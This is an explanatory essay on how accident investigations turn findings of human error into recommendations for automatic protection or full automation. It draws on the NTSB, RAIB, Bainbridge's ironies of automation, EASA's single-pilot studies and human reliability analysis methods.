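# Recommendations for full automation in accident reports

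## What accident investigators do and what a control loop is

An accident investigation is an official inquiry into how an accident happened, intended to prevent similar accidents. Investigators often find that a person made a mistake, such as a train driver passing a stop signal or a pilot letting the speed fall too low. They then have to propose a remedy, which may be to give the task to a machine. Such proposals range from a buzzer in the driver's cab to a driverless train.

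Stopping a train at a red signal is a simple example. The driver has to see the signal and stop before it. In 2008 a passenger train driver in the United States missed a stop signal while sending text messages, and his train hit a freight train. The collision killed 25 people, including the driver, and injured 101, according to Barry Strauch in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017).

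### Who investigates, and why they stand apart

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in aviation, railways, roads, shipping and pipelines. According to its page *The Investigative Process*, most of its cases are in aviation, roughly 1,200 a year, while the other four areas together add around 60. The NTSB tries to finish each investigation within 12 to 24 months.

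Congress set up the Board in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, then moved it out in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the Department has operating and regulatory duties, so an accident may point to a fault in the Department's own work. Suppose a train passes a red signal on a line where the regulator never required automatic brakes. Investigators must then also examine the regulator's choice, and the regulator is poorly placed to do that itself.

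Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) was set up as a result of Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail accident. It is part of the Department for Transport, but its Chief Inspector reports on accidents directly to the Secretary of State. RAIB's *Leaflet 01* (2012) describes it as independent of the railway industry, the safety regulators and the prosecutors.

Neither body decides who is to blame. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board report in civil suits for damages over the accident. RAIB shares physical evidence and documents with the police and the regulator but keeps witness statements to itself. RAIB staff told the trade magazine RailStaff (2022) that legislation sets this rule, and that they want witnesses to be as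 open as possible with them. A driver who had been texting has a reason to keep quiet if a prosecutor could obtain his statement.

Other bodies pursue blame in parallel. The British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), says it may investigate the same accident for breaches of health and safety law. In the United States, local police or the FBI lead the investigation if the event turns out to be a crime.

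### Finding, probable cause, recommendation

An NTSB report contains three easily confused kinds of statement. A finding is a conclusion on a particular point, for example that the signal showed red, that the brakes worked, that the driver did not apply them, or that the line had no equipment to apply them automatically. The probable cause is what the Board determines caused the accident. A safety recommendation is a formal proposal for preventing a recurrence, which the Board addresses to whoever is best placed to act on it.

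The companies involved usually know the equipment best, so the NTSB lets them help gather the facts as "parties" to the investigation. They do not take part in the analysis that follows. In the last stage, according to an NTSB presentation, staff bring the proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations to a public meeting, and the Board members decide by majority vote. Members can file a dissent.

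Of these statements, the recommendation is the least constrained by evidence from the wreck. Recorders and measurements can establish that the driver did not brake, but not that a machine would do better over the next thirty years, because no machine was driving. A probable cause such as "the driver did not respond to the stop signal" could equally support a ban on phones in cabs, a warning device, automatic brakes or the removal of the driver. Formal cost-benefit studies did not fill this gap either, at least in 2008, when the NTSB noted that it did not conduct them for its recommendations.

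The recipient of a safety recommendation is normally free to refuse it. The NTSB has no regulatory or enforcement powers. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but may refuse them. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that recipients may also propose another solution that meets the same safety objective. In Britain, RAIB addresses its recommendations to the safety authority or another public body, and the authority ensures that the company concerned considers them. ORR can close a recommendation once the company has shown what it did or justified doing nothing.

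By August 2024 the NTSB counted more than 12,700 closed recommendations, and recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of them. That rate measures compliance and does not show whether accidents became rarer.

### The control loop

Driving towards a signal is a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing a process, deciding what to do and acting on it. To see what a machine might take over, it helps to split the deciding in two, which gives four parts:

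- Sensing: the driver sees the light and reads the speed.
- Analysis: the driver works out that the signal applies to this track, how far away it is and how much distance the train needs to stop.
- Decision: the driver chooses to brake now.
- Action: the driver moves the brake handle.

Then the driver looks again, and the cycle repeats until the train stops. People who study human error in nuclear plants divide the process in a similar way. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists detection, understanding, decision making and action execution, and adds coordination between teams.

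An error can occur at any of these points. The texting driver never sensed the signal. A driver who reads the signal for the neighbouring track has sensed it correctly but made a mistake in the analysis.

The loop leaves little time before braking must begin. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a train is running at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 0.75 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, so 900 / 1.5 = 600 metres. If the driver can first see the red light from 900 metres away, the train can travel 300 metres before it has to brake, which takes 10 seconds. Sensing, analysis and decision all have to fit into those 10 seconds.

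### Four arrangements for the same train

When a driver alone controls the train, a person carries out every step of the control loop. If the driver looks at a phone for eleven seconds, the train passes the signal.

A warning device does some of the sensing for the driver by detecting a red signal and making a noise in the cab. The driver must still understand the noise, decide what to do and brake, so the device can help a distracted driver but not an unconscious one. It also depends on the driver tolerating it. Strauch notes that operators who hear many false alarms sometimes silence them, and that investigators traced a 1987 passenger train accident that killed 16 people to operators silencing alerts.

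With automatic braking, the driver drives as before while equipment follows the train's speed and its distance from the signal. If the train is still at full speed a little more than 600 metres out, the equipment applies the brakes. This is automatic protection: a machine that leaves a person in control but acts by itself when a defined limit is about to be crossed. (Railways have built many versions, and they differ in how much they supervise.)

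On a driverless train, a machine runs the whole control loop from departure to arrival. This is full automation only if no person has to approve the machine's actions, monitor it or take over from it. A train with an empty cab is not fully automated if a controller in a distant room has to watch its progress and stop it when something looks wrong. In that case, the railway has replaced the driver with a human monitor, a person whose task is to watch automation and step in when it fails.

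Automatic protection and full automation are different proposals that need different evidence. An automatic brake needs a limit to enforce and a safe state to fall back on, meaning a condition in which the hazard is contained without further control. A stationary train is usually in a safe state. A driverless train also has to handle the driver's other tasks, such as responding to a trespasser on the track, smoke in a carriage, a door that won't close or a failed signal. A driver missing a red light is good evidence for an automatic brake, but a case for removing the driver has to cover these other tasks too.

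### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic warning against treating automation as a cure for human error is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect.

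Bainbridge begins by arguing that designers who want to eliminate the operator because they consider him unreliable also make errors, and that these errors can be a major source of operating problems. She had no numbers for this. She wrote that people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret. Her claim is still plausible, since people also make the designs.

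The designer then automates what he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the tasks that were too awkward to specify. Nobody chose those tasks as a sensible job for a person. The operator usually also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Experienced plant operators change a setting with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the plant swings around its target. After a long time only monitoring, an expert may perform like a novice. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also worried that later generations of operators would lack the experience of the first, who had run the plant by hand before they monitored it.

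Operators also need a shorter-term kind of knowledge, a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment. In manually run plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who is monitoring an automated plant and must suddenly act does not have that time. They also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

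Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The more serious problem is checking the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the monitor cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

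If a self-driving train misses a red light, the monitor in the cab has the same 10 seconds as any driver. But the monitor may not have braked by hand for months, and must first realise that the train is not going to brake.

Bainbridge still favored automation in some cases. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The hard cases are processes that someone must keep stable because they cannot just be stopped, such as an aircraft in flight. By her rule, automatic braking at a red signal is an easy case. It also keeps the driver in practice, because the driver still does the driving.

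Most of her argument concerns the person who remains as a monitor or a backup. If a proposal to automate would create a system that really needs nobody to monitor it or take over, her points about fading skill and failing attention would not apply, though her point about designers still would.

### Strauch's reassessment

Strauch worked on accident investigations at the NTSB. In 2017 he checked Bainbridge's list of ironies against some thirty years of accidents and judged them unresolved. One of his cases almost exactly fits her prediction about swinging around the target. The captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea state into its automatic navigation system. When alarms sounded, they raised the steering limit, which silenced the alarms but made the steering worse. They then handed over to the second mate, who knew nothing about the settings. As the ship's turns grew,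 he switched the system off and steered by hand, but his corrections made the turns even bigger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured.

He also found the same lapse in three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013. Each time, the pilots relied on an autothrottle, a device that holds a chosen speed, and did not notice that it had stopped doing so. The aviation industry circulates its accident reports unusually widely, so one would expect it to have learned from the first accident.

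Strauch added other problems to Bainbridge's list. Automation can hide a pilot's weaknesses until conditions expose them. Designers also add functions faster than companies train people to use them, so operators can be fully qualified on a system they only partly understand.

All of these cases are accidents, and accident files do not record the occasions when a monitor caught a fault and nothing happened. Strauch reported that accidents had become rarer over the same period. Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year, whereas when he wrote, the latest fatal ones dated from 2013 and 2009. He allowed that this might be a statistical aberration but thought it more likely that operations had become safer, and he credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. He singled out systems that warn pilots of high ground and of other aircraft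 on a conflicting path but leave the flying to the pilot. The record he describes therefore supports using machines to help a person, but it offers little evidence either way about removing the person.

He expected the ironies to last because no developer could promise a system free of anomalies and the public would keep demanding a human backup.

### Who is left when nobody is on board

Even a system with no human ready to take over still depends on people. Bainbridge opened her paper by citing a remark by Bibby and colleagues that highly automated electric power networks still need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about proposals for "unmanned" nuclear plants, where people still design, deploy, configure and maintain the system and sometimes intervene from a distance. They write that "unmanned" does not imply "human-error-free".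 Their own data come from people working at simulated control-room screens, so they argue this point without measuring it, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong.

Somebody chose the driverless train's braking distance of 600 metres. If the train needs 700 metres on wet rails, it will stop up to 100 metres beyond the signal, and so will every other train with the same setting. Unlike a driver's lapse, which puts one train at risk on one day, the wrong setting stays in the configuration until somebody finds it.

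## How a report moves from human error to a recommendation to automate

Investigators usually take four steps to reach a recommendation to automate. They reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the causal factors, ask what would have prevented the accident, and choose a remedy. The first step is the best supported by evidence, and each later step relies more on judgement.

After the 2008 collision involving the texting driver, at Chatsworth in California, for example, the NTSB used recorders, phone records and tests of the signals and brakes to establish the sequence of events. In its 2010 report, it named the driver's texting as the cause and the lack of positive train control as a contributing factor. Positive train control is the American term for equipment that brakes a train automatically before it passes a red signal. The Board added that such equipment would have stopped the train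 in time.

That last statement is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. To test it, an investigator keeps everything as it was on the day, changes one thing and works out what follows. This is straightforward at Chatsworth because the signal was red and the brakes worked, so equipment that tracked the train's speed and its distance from the signal would have braked in time.

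The test is only meaningful for a particular machine, with its own sensors, settings and any faults it had that day. If a wiring fault had turned the signal green, an automatic brake that relies on the signalling would have let the train through, just as a driver would. An investigator who asks whether "a machine" would have prevented the accident may be imagining one that never has a bad sensor or a wrong setting, which would prevent every accident.

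A more serious difficulty is that several remedies can pass the same counterfactual test. An automatic brake would have prevented the collision, and so would a driverless train that obeyed its signals. An investigator therefore needs some other reason to choose between adding a brake as a backup for the driver and replacing the driver.

Accidents do not usually come down to one missing precaution, either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that many accidents happen even when every part of a system works as intended. It uses the space shuttle Challenger as an example. A rubber seal failed in the cold. A better seal would have saved that launch, but it would not have changed an organisation that launched even though some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the risk. Similarly, a railway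 that supervises its drivers badly may also maintain its driverless trains badly.

### Why the remedy is often a machine

Safety engineers have a standard way of ranking remedies, the hierarchy of controls. It usually has five levels, given here from strongest to weakest with the railway as the example:

- Elimination removes the hazard. The railway builds a second track, so that trains in opposite directions no longer share one.
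- Substitution replaces the hazard with a smaller one, such as slower trains.
- Engineering controls put a barrier between the hazard and the people it could hurt. The automatic brake belongs here.
- Administrative controls are rules, training, supervision and warning signs.
- Personal protective equipment, such as a helmet, comes last. It is of little use to train passengers.

The levels are in this order because the lower ones depend on people doing the right thing every time. The driver at Chatsworth ignored a rule against using his phone. An automatic brake works whether or not the driver follows the rule. An investigator who finds that a rule has failed will therefore tend to look one level up, to engineering controls, which in a modern cab or cockpit are often computers.

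This is a good argument for automatic protection, but it does much less for full automation. The hazard on a railway is a heavy train moving towards another one, and a driverless train is just as heavy. Removing the driver may sound like elimination, but it eliminates a person and leaves the hazard where it was. In the terms of the hierarchy it is one more engineering control, on the same level as the automatic brake. (The case is different when the operator is the one in danger. If a robot replaces a diver, there is no longer a diver to drown.)

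The hierarchy also ranks remedies by kind, which is a weak guide to how good a particular remedy is. A neglected automatic brake may improve safety less than a well-enforced rule, and testing the brake also depends on somebody following a rule.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker agrees with the engineers' low ranking of rules and training but does not share their preference for equipment. In *Making Recommendations*, a chapter of his field guide to human error, he argues that people told to be careful stay careful only until the memory of the accident fades, that new procedures conflict with the demands of the work or get lost among all the others, and that dismissing the person at fault leaves the problem in place for the next person. But another chapter, *Abandoning the Fallacy of a Quick Fix*, lists "adding just a little bit more technology" as a false remedy alongside reprimands and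 retraining. He worries that the pressure to produce findings quickly after a prominent accident leads to shallow investigations, and so to shallow remedies. His position is compatible with the engineers' if investigators work out why the person erred before they choose the equipment.

Practicality also shapes the choice. For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Ideally, investigators find the causes of an accident and then fix them. The interviews revealed a wide range of factors that lead investigations to depart from this ideal, and most resembled the organisational problems behind accidents more than errors of reasoning. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those for which somebody could already put a practical remedy in place.

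The available remedies partly determine which causes a report contains. Investigators had little reason to list the absence of automatic brakes as a cause until the brakes were on the market. After that, the missing brakes were an obvious finding, and the recommendation to install them followed. The same effect can work against automation if investigators leave out a machine that would help because nobody makes it yet. An interview study of this size can't show how often either happens, but it suggests that recommendations to automate partly reflect what was for sale at the time.

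### How far official reports go

Well-known reports suggest that investigators usually stop well short of recommending that the operator be removed. Asking what would have prevented the error would often lead to that recommendation, since a person who isn't there can't make the mistake. The reports also suggest that when investigators want a machine to act, they want it to intervene when a limit is reached.

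In the Chatsworth report, the NTSB treated the automatic brake as the missing safeguard and did not propose driverless trains. It didn't need to recommend the brake again, because Congress had passed a law a month after the collision requiring railways to install it. The Board still wanted better supervision, so its new recommendations were for cameras and sound recorders in the cab to let managers check whether drivers were obeying the rules.

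The German report on the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which killed 71 people, goes further. One aircraft's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb while the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow the system over the controller. For a few seconds, the system would then analyse the situation and decide what to do, and the pilots would only carry out its decision. This comes close to recommending full automation, but it covers only a single manoeuvre.

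Some recommendations call for less use of automation. After a 2013 accident involving the autothrottle, in which an Asiana Airlines crew got too slow on the approach to San Francisco, the NTSB recommended that the airline have its pilots fly more by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights. It also recommended a better warning for aircraft that are getting too low and slow. The pilots' failure to watch their speed, taken alone, might have suggested a call for more automation.

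These few famous cases fit the hypothesis that investigators recommend automatic protection and warnings more often than removing the operator, but only a count across many reports could confirm it.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), describes Uber's argument for removing pilots from an air taxi service it once planned for cities. Uber proposed to improve safety by studying the root causes of past crashes. It noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, and concluded that operators would want to reach full autonomy "as quickly as possible" to be as safe as possible. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, although each premise is reasonable.

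### What the counterfactual leaves out

For any dangerous situation there are four possibilities, depending on how the person does and how the machine would do in the person's place.

| | The machine would have coped | The machine would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The person failed** | An accident that automation would have prevented | An accident either way |
| **The person coped** | No accident either way | An accident that automation would have added |

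Accident investigators see only the cases in the top row, because those in the bottom row produce no accidents to investigate. If they ask of each case whether a machine would have done better, the machine can at worst equal the human. A set of these cases will therefore favour the machine, however poor it is, as long as it would have prevented at least one of the accidents.

The bottom right cell covers two kinds of event. In one, a person deals with a problem that the machine could not have handled. In the other, the machine creates a danger when nothing was wrong, as when the Boeing 737 MAX pushed its nose down because of false sensor readings.

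Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story from the Second World War. To decide where to armour their aircraft, the Allies plotted the bullet holes on those that returned. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour should go where the returning aircraft had no holes, rather than in the obvious place, where the holes were. Accident investigation has the reverse problem, because its sample contains the lost aircraft and leaves out the ones that got home.

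Accident data leave out a very large number of flights on which the crew handled a problem and no accident followed. Analyses of these data implicate human error in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents, the figure that advocates of automation tend to cite. But a 2013 report by a flight deck automation working group, set up by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry, found that crews must deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of flights. Holbrook and colleagues cite this figure and add that in most cases the recovery is seamless. They also put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at 2 in 10 million.

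At these rates, five million flights would include about one fatal accident and about a million flights on which the crew handled a malfunction. If one in 100,000 of those malfunctions would have killed people without a pilot, pilots prevent ten fatal accidents for each one that happens. If it is one in ten million, they prevent only a tenth of an accident, and keeping them would need some other justification.

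Nobody can tell from an accident report what share belongs in the right column of the table. Many of the malfunctions must be minor, and a well-designed machine could deal with a good part of them. The 20 percent figure also counts only faults in the aircraft, not the storms, blocked runways or confusing instructions that crews work around. So it shows that the bottom row of the table is large, but not how much of that row belongs in the right column.

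### NASA's search for the missing data

The NASA team looked for ways to collect evidence on what people do right. It interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers, gave the controllers a questionnaire on how often they did certain helpful things, and checked recorded flight data for signs of the same habits. The team used a framework that divides resilient performance into four abilities: anticipating what may happen, monitoring for it, responding to it, and learning from it.

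The flight data contained examples that no accident report would. On one flight, the crew reset the selected speed early, which kept the plane from going too fast at 1,000 feet. On another, the crew got the same result by slowing the descent. The team also looked at where on the taxi route pilots leaving Barcelona checked their control surfaces, to see how crews fit a necessary job around their other work. The team needed the interviews to learn why the pilots did what the recordings showed.

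The pilots and controllers could readily give examples of adapting to small disturbances but had rarely reported them. They saw it as simply their job. Existing systems collect reports of events that make flying less safe, so a pilot who prevents a problem usually leaves no record of it.

Airlines and air traffic services have surveys in which trained observers watch normal work. Most of these record how people recover once a threat or an error has appeared. Such records are closer to what is needed than accident files, but they leave out actions taken before any problem appears, such as a pilot slowing down. British and Irish air traffic services have tried a survey that focuses on these early actions, although it covers only five of them, including how controllers scan and listen.

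Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. It compared each flight with the published arrival procedure, which sets a path and heights for the descent. Only 12.4 percent complied fully. Some of the other pilots may have been avoiding storms, and some may have deviated for no good reason, but the data do not separate the two. An engineer who designed a pilotless aircraft to fly the published procedure would not be reproducing what pilots actually do, and would not know which of the differences matter.

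The report's evidence is limited because the team used data it could get quickly, studied individuals rather than crews, and was mainly trying out methods. It did not estimate how many accidents people prevent. The report claims that without an understanding of how people contribute to safety, any prediction of how safe an autonomous system will be is "incomplete and inherently suspect". That is right, but it applies equally to a prediction that the autonomous system would be less safe.

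Waiting to see what happens after a change is a poor way to judge it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that in a system with one fatal accident per 10 million operations, a safety measure's effect can take up to six years to show in the accident statistics. By then many other things will have changed too, making the measure's effect hard to isolate.

### Taking away one pilot

European regulators recently had to consider what would be lost if a person were absent. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other slept, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations. This is far from full automation, since a pilot stays at the controls, but it relies on automation to make up for the absent one.

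In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) looked at whether flying with one pilot asleep would be as safe as flying with two awake. They started from a description of what a two-pilot crew does in situations such as a fire, a sick passenger or a change of speed, and worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

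The clearest loss was cross-checking. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and it went uncorrected until the second pilot returned to the cockpit and they reviewed the decision together. On an ordinary flight, the second pilot might have caught it within seconds, and no investigator would have heard about it.

The second pilot also notices when the first becomes ill. In a simulation study, this took 90 seconds on average. The colleague can see sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd control input, and can ask whether something is wrong. Rutten and colleagues judged that the available sensors could not detect incapacitation as well as a colleague can, especially when it is only partial. A computer could look for illogical inputs instead, but a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time during a quiet cruise, so there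 may be no inputs to judge.

Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a full crew, because people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking and tend to overestimate how well they are functioning. The researchers' procedure therefore included a recovery period before the woken pilot took part again. Most participants in one experiment had difficulty keeping to it, and several thought a fixed wait unrealistic in real operations. The manufacturers planned for one pilot to fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. That pilot would have to stay strapped in, although healthy pilots go to the toilet on average a little more than every two hours.

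Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well during a single-pilot stretch as in normal flight. The same experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one. The researchers also could not judge how much the manufacturers' planned systems would help, because the manufacturers had not supplied details of them.

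EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concluded in 2025 that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that smaller crews were as safe as two-pilot crews. It did not find that smaller crews are more dangerous. EASA wants manufacturers to develop new cockpit technology first, and airlines to use it with two pilots on board. If data from those flights show a safety benefit, the agency may consider smaller crews.

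EASA sets a much higher standard for the machine than the counterfactual in an accident report, which needs only one case in which the machine would have helped. EASA wants evidence that something covers each of the jobs the absent pilot was doing, including those nobody had listed until researchers looked for them. Its approach also allows the technology to be tested while a second person is still there to catch its mistakes. Better safety in that role doesn't yet show that the machine can work safely without the person, but its failures are less likely to kill anyone while people find out whether it can.

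### Better information for the people in control

An investigator can also recommend giving people better information while leaving every decision to them. The collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025 led to such a recommendation. A regional jet operating as an American Airlines flight and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

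Many aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position. The NTSB proposed that wherever the rules require ADS-B Out, aircraft should also carry ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts, shows the traffic on a display and can sound an alert. ADS-B In improves sensing and some of the analysis in the control loop, but the pilots still decide and act.

According to AVweb, an aviation news site, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said simulations indicated that the jet's crew could have had an alert 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before, much longer than the 10 seconds available to the train driver in the earlier example. The claim that an alert would have prevented the collision is still weaker than the same claim about an automatic brake, because it assumes that the pilots would have understood the alert and turned the right way. The NTSB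 accordingly claimed only that the information could have supported earlier action. The assumption about the pilots seems fair, since they would have had most of a minute to respond.

This was one of 50 recommendations the NTSB issued after the investigation. The FAA has not said whether it will write the rule. In September 2026, according to AVweb, the Board told Reuters that the FAA's replies to 11 of 33 recommendations were unacceptable. Homendy complained that the Board had to keep recommending the equipment after repeated tragedies.

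"Unacceptable" is a formal grade that the NTSB can give a recipient's response while a recommendation is open. The NTSB keeps each recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up. When it closes one, it grades the final action in much the same way, with separate labels for recommendations that it has reconsidered or that no longer apply. A bad grade carries no penalty, but it puts the disagreement on the public record. The other 22 replies were not necessarily good, because some may still have been awaiting assessment.

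The grades record whether the NTSB is satisfied, but a recipient can reduce the risk in ways the Board did not ask for. In this case the FAA has mostly worked on keeping aircraft apart. It restricted helicopter traffic near the airport and cut hourly arrivals from 36 to 26, then raised them to 30 after a safety assessment and the addition of tower staff, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*, which summarises a report by the trade outlet AeroTime. In May 2026 the FAA said it had also stopped relying on visual separation, in which people keep aircraft apart by sight, between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports. Controllers now have to separate them by radar or height.

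Moving the helicopters away comes close to elimination, the top of the hierarchy of controls, and it doesn't require a computer to take over or a pilot to hear an alert. But it protects only the places where the FAA has changed the routes or the rules, while ADS-B In would be on board wherever the aircraft flew. AVweb reported that the agency had completed its route reviews in four cities and was still working on six others.

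A 2026 review that Congress commissioned from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made 25 recommendations, according to UA.News. They include changes to both flight operations and cockpit equipment. For operations, the review recommended spreading flights more evenly over the hour and asking whether the Army could move routine training flights to another time or place, or into a simulator. For the cockpit, it recommended certifying collision-avoidance systems for helicopters faster and giving priority to ADS-B In displays and alerts on aircraft that have no such system.

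## Calculating whether removing the human lowers the risk

An accident report can show that a person failed, but judging whether a machine would do better also requires estimating how often the machine would fail, how often each would act when nothing was wrong, and how serious the consequences of each kind of error would be. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) combine these quantities in a simple rule for choosing between a person and a machine. The rule applies to tasks that consist of detecting a failure and responding to it, such as stopping the flow into a fuel tank before it overflows.

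There are two ways to get this task wrong. In a miss, the tank is about to overflow and the flow continues. In a false alarm, the person or machine stops the flow although the level is fine. The expected loss is the average cost of these errors per filling:

expected loss = *p* × P(miss) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

*p* is the prior probability of a failure, the share of fillings in which the tank would overflow if nobody intervened. P(miss) is the probability of not responding when there is a failure, and P(false alarm) is the probability of responding when there is none. An analyst calculates the loss once with the person's error rates and once with the machine's, then chooses whichever has the lower loss. The prior probability and the costs are the same in both calculations because they don't depend on who does the task. Sheridan and Parasuraman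 also count the benefits of correct decisions, which the formula above includes if each cost measures how much worse the error is than the right decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one filling in 1,000 would overflow and that an overflow costs £10 million. The person misses more overflows than the machine does but rarely stops the flow needlessly.

| | Misses | False alarms | Expected loss per filling if a needless stop costs £10,000 | Expected loss per filling if a needless stop costs £100,000 |
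|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | £1,010 | £1,100 |
| **Machine** | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | £300 | £2,100 |

The machine and the person are equal if a needless stop costs about £47,000. At £10,000, the machine is clearly better. At £100,000, perhaps because a sudden stop damages equipment further along the pipe, the person is better, even though the person misses ten times as many overflows. False alarms matter this much because overflows are rare, so the machine has 999 chances to stop the flow needlessly for every chance to miss an overflow.

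The prior probability usually comes from operating records, and the machine's error rates come from tests and experience with similar equipment. The person's error rates are harder to get, because a count of errors is not a probability. *2025: the year of the RABYTS*, an article by the British rail safety body RSSB, gives a total of 294 signals passed at danger in a year. Converting that total to a probability of missing a red signal means dividing it by the number of times trains approached one. RSSB and the University of Huddersfield built a toolkit to estimate this number from records of signals and train movements.

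According to RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger*, empty passenger trains meet over 4.5 times as many red signals per mile as passenger trains in service, and freight trains meet 2.3 times as many. A driver of empty trains could therefore pass more red signals per mile than a driver carrying passengers, without being more likely to miss any given one.

### How analysts estimate human error

Most tasks in a power station or chemical works have no such count, so analysts estimate the error rates with human reliability analysis. One of the oldest methods is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to use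 it. The analysts visit the plant, walk through the task with the people who do it, and divide it into steps. They draw a tree that branches at each step into success and failure, and give each failure a nominal probability from the handbook. Then they adjust these probabilities for influences such as stress and for dependence between errors, allow for the chance that somebody notices and corrects an error, and calculate the overall probability of failure.

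For example, suppose an operator has to notice an alarm, identify the right tank and press the right button, and that the nominal error probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005. The probability of failing somewhere is about 0.035. If stress doubles each error probability, it rises to about 0.07. Now suppose a colleague checks the work. If the colleague is just as fallible but completely independent, both fail with a probability of about 0.005. If the colleague tends to trust the operator and catches only half of the errors, the figure is about 0.034, seven times as high. (These numbers are invented too.)

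SPAR-H is a shorter method used by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both, rates the influences on a worksheet, and calculates the adjusted probability. The analyst then allows for dependence and applies a minimum value so that the result can't be implausibly low. The NRC also has a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, in which the analyst looks for possible failures in the same five functions that Xiao and colleagues used, from detection to coordination between teams.

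Bell and Swain acknowledged that the handbook's estimates were weak. Most were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. The uncertainty range around each estimate rested on judgement, and they warned against reading it as a statistical confidence interval. Unless the handbook states otherwise, its nominal values also assume that the plant is running normally, that stress is at the best level for performance, and that the staff have at least six months' experience in their positions. Someone taking over from failed automation is by definition not in a normal situation, so a nominal value probably understates that person's chance of error.

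They expected a planned data bank to reduce the uncertainty considerably. Almost thirty years later, the Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) reported that the field still lacked data. It cites a review for Britain's safety regulator that found 72 methods and considered 17 of them potentially useful. Nobody had conclusively validated any of them. The Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, notes that a simple task with an error probability of 0.0001 in ideal laboratory conditions could easily reach 0.1 under heavy stress or distraction. That is a thousandfold increase, and workload can change from one hour to the next.

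The Energy Institute concludes that such an analysis is often most useful for understanding the task better. An analyst who finds that two buttons look alike can recommend changing one without knowing exactly how often people confuse them. But comparing a person with a machine requires the error rate, and the Institute warns that people forget an estimate's caveats and then treat it as an accurate measure of the risk.

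### How much credit an operator gets for answering an alarm

Process plants deal with this uncertainty partly by convention. IEC 61511 is an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. Its supporting guidance, which the Energy Institute quotes, lets a company claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by up to a factor of 10 without having to comply with the standard. The company may therefore assume that the response fails only one in every ten times it is needed. It still has to describe the necessary response, ensure there is enough time for it, and train the operator. To claim more than a factor of 10, it has to design the whole arrangement to the standard.

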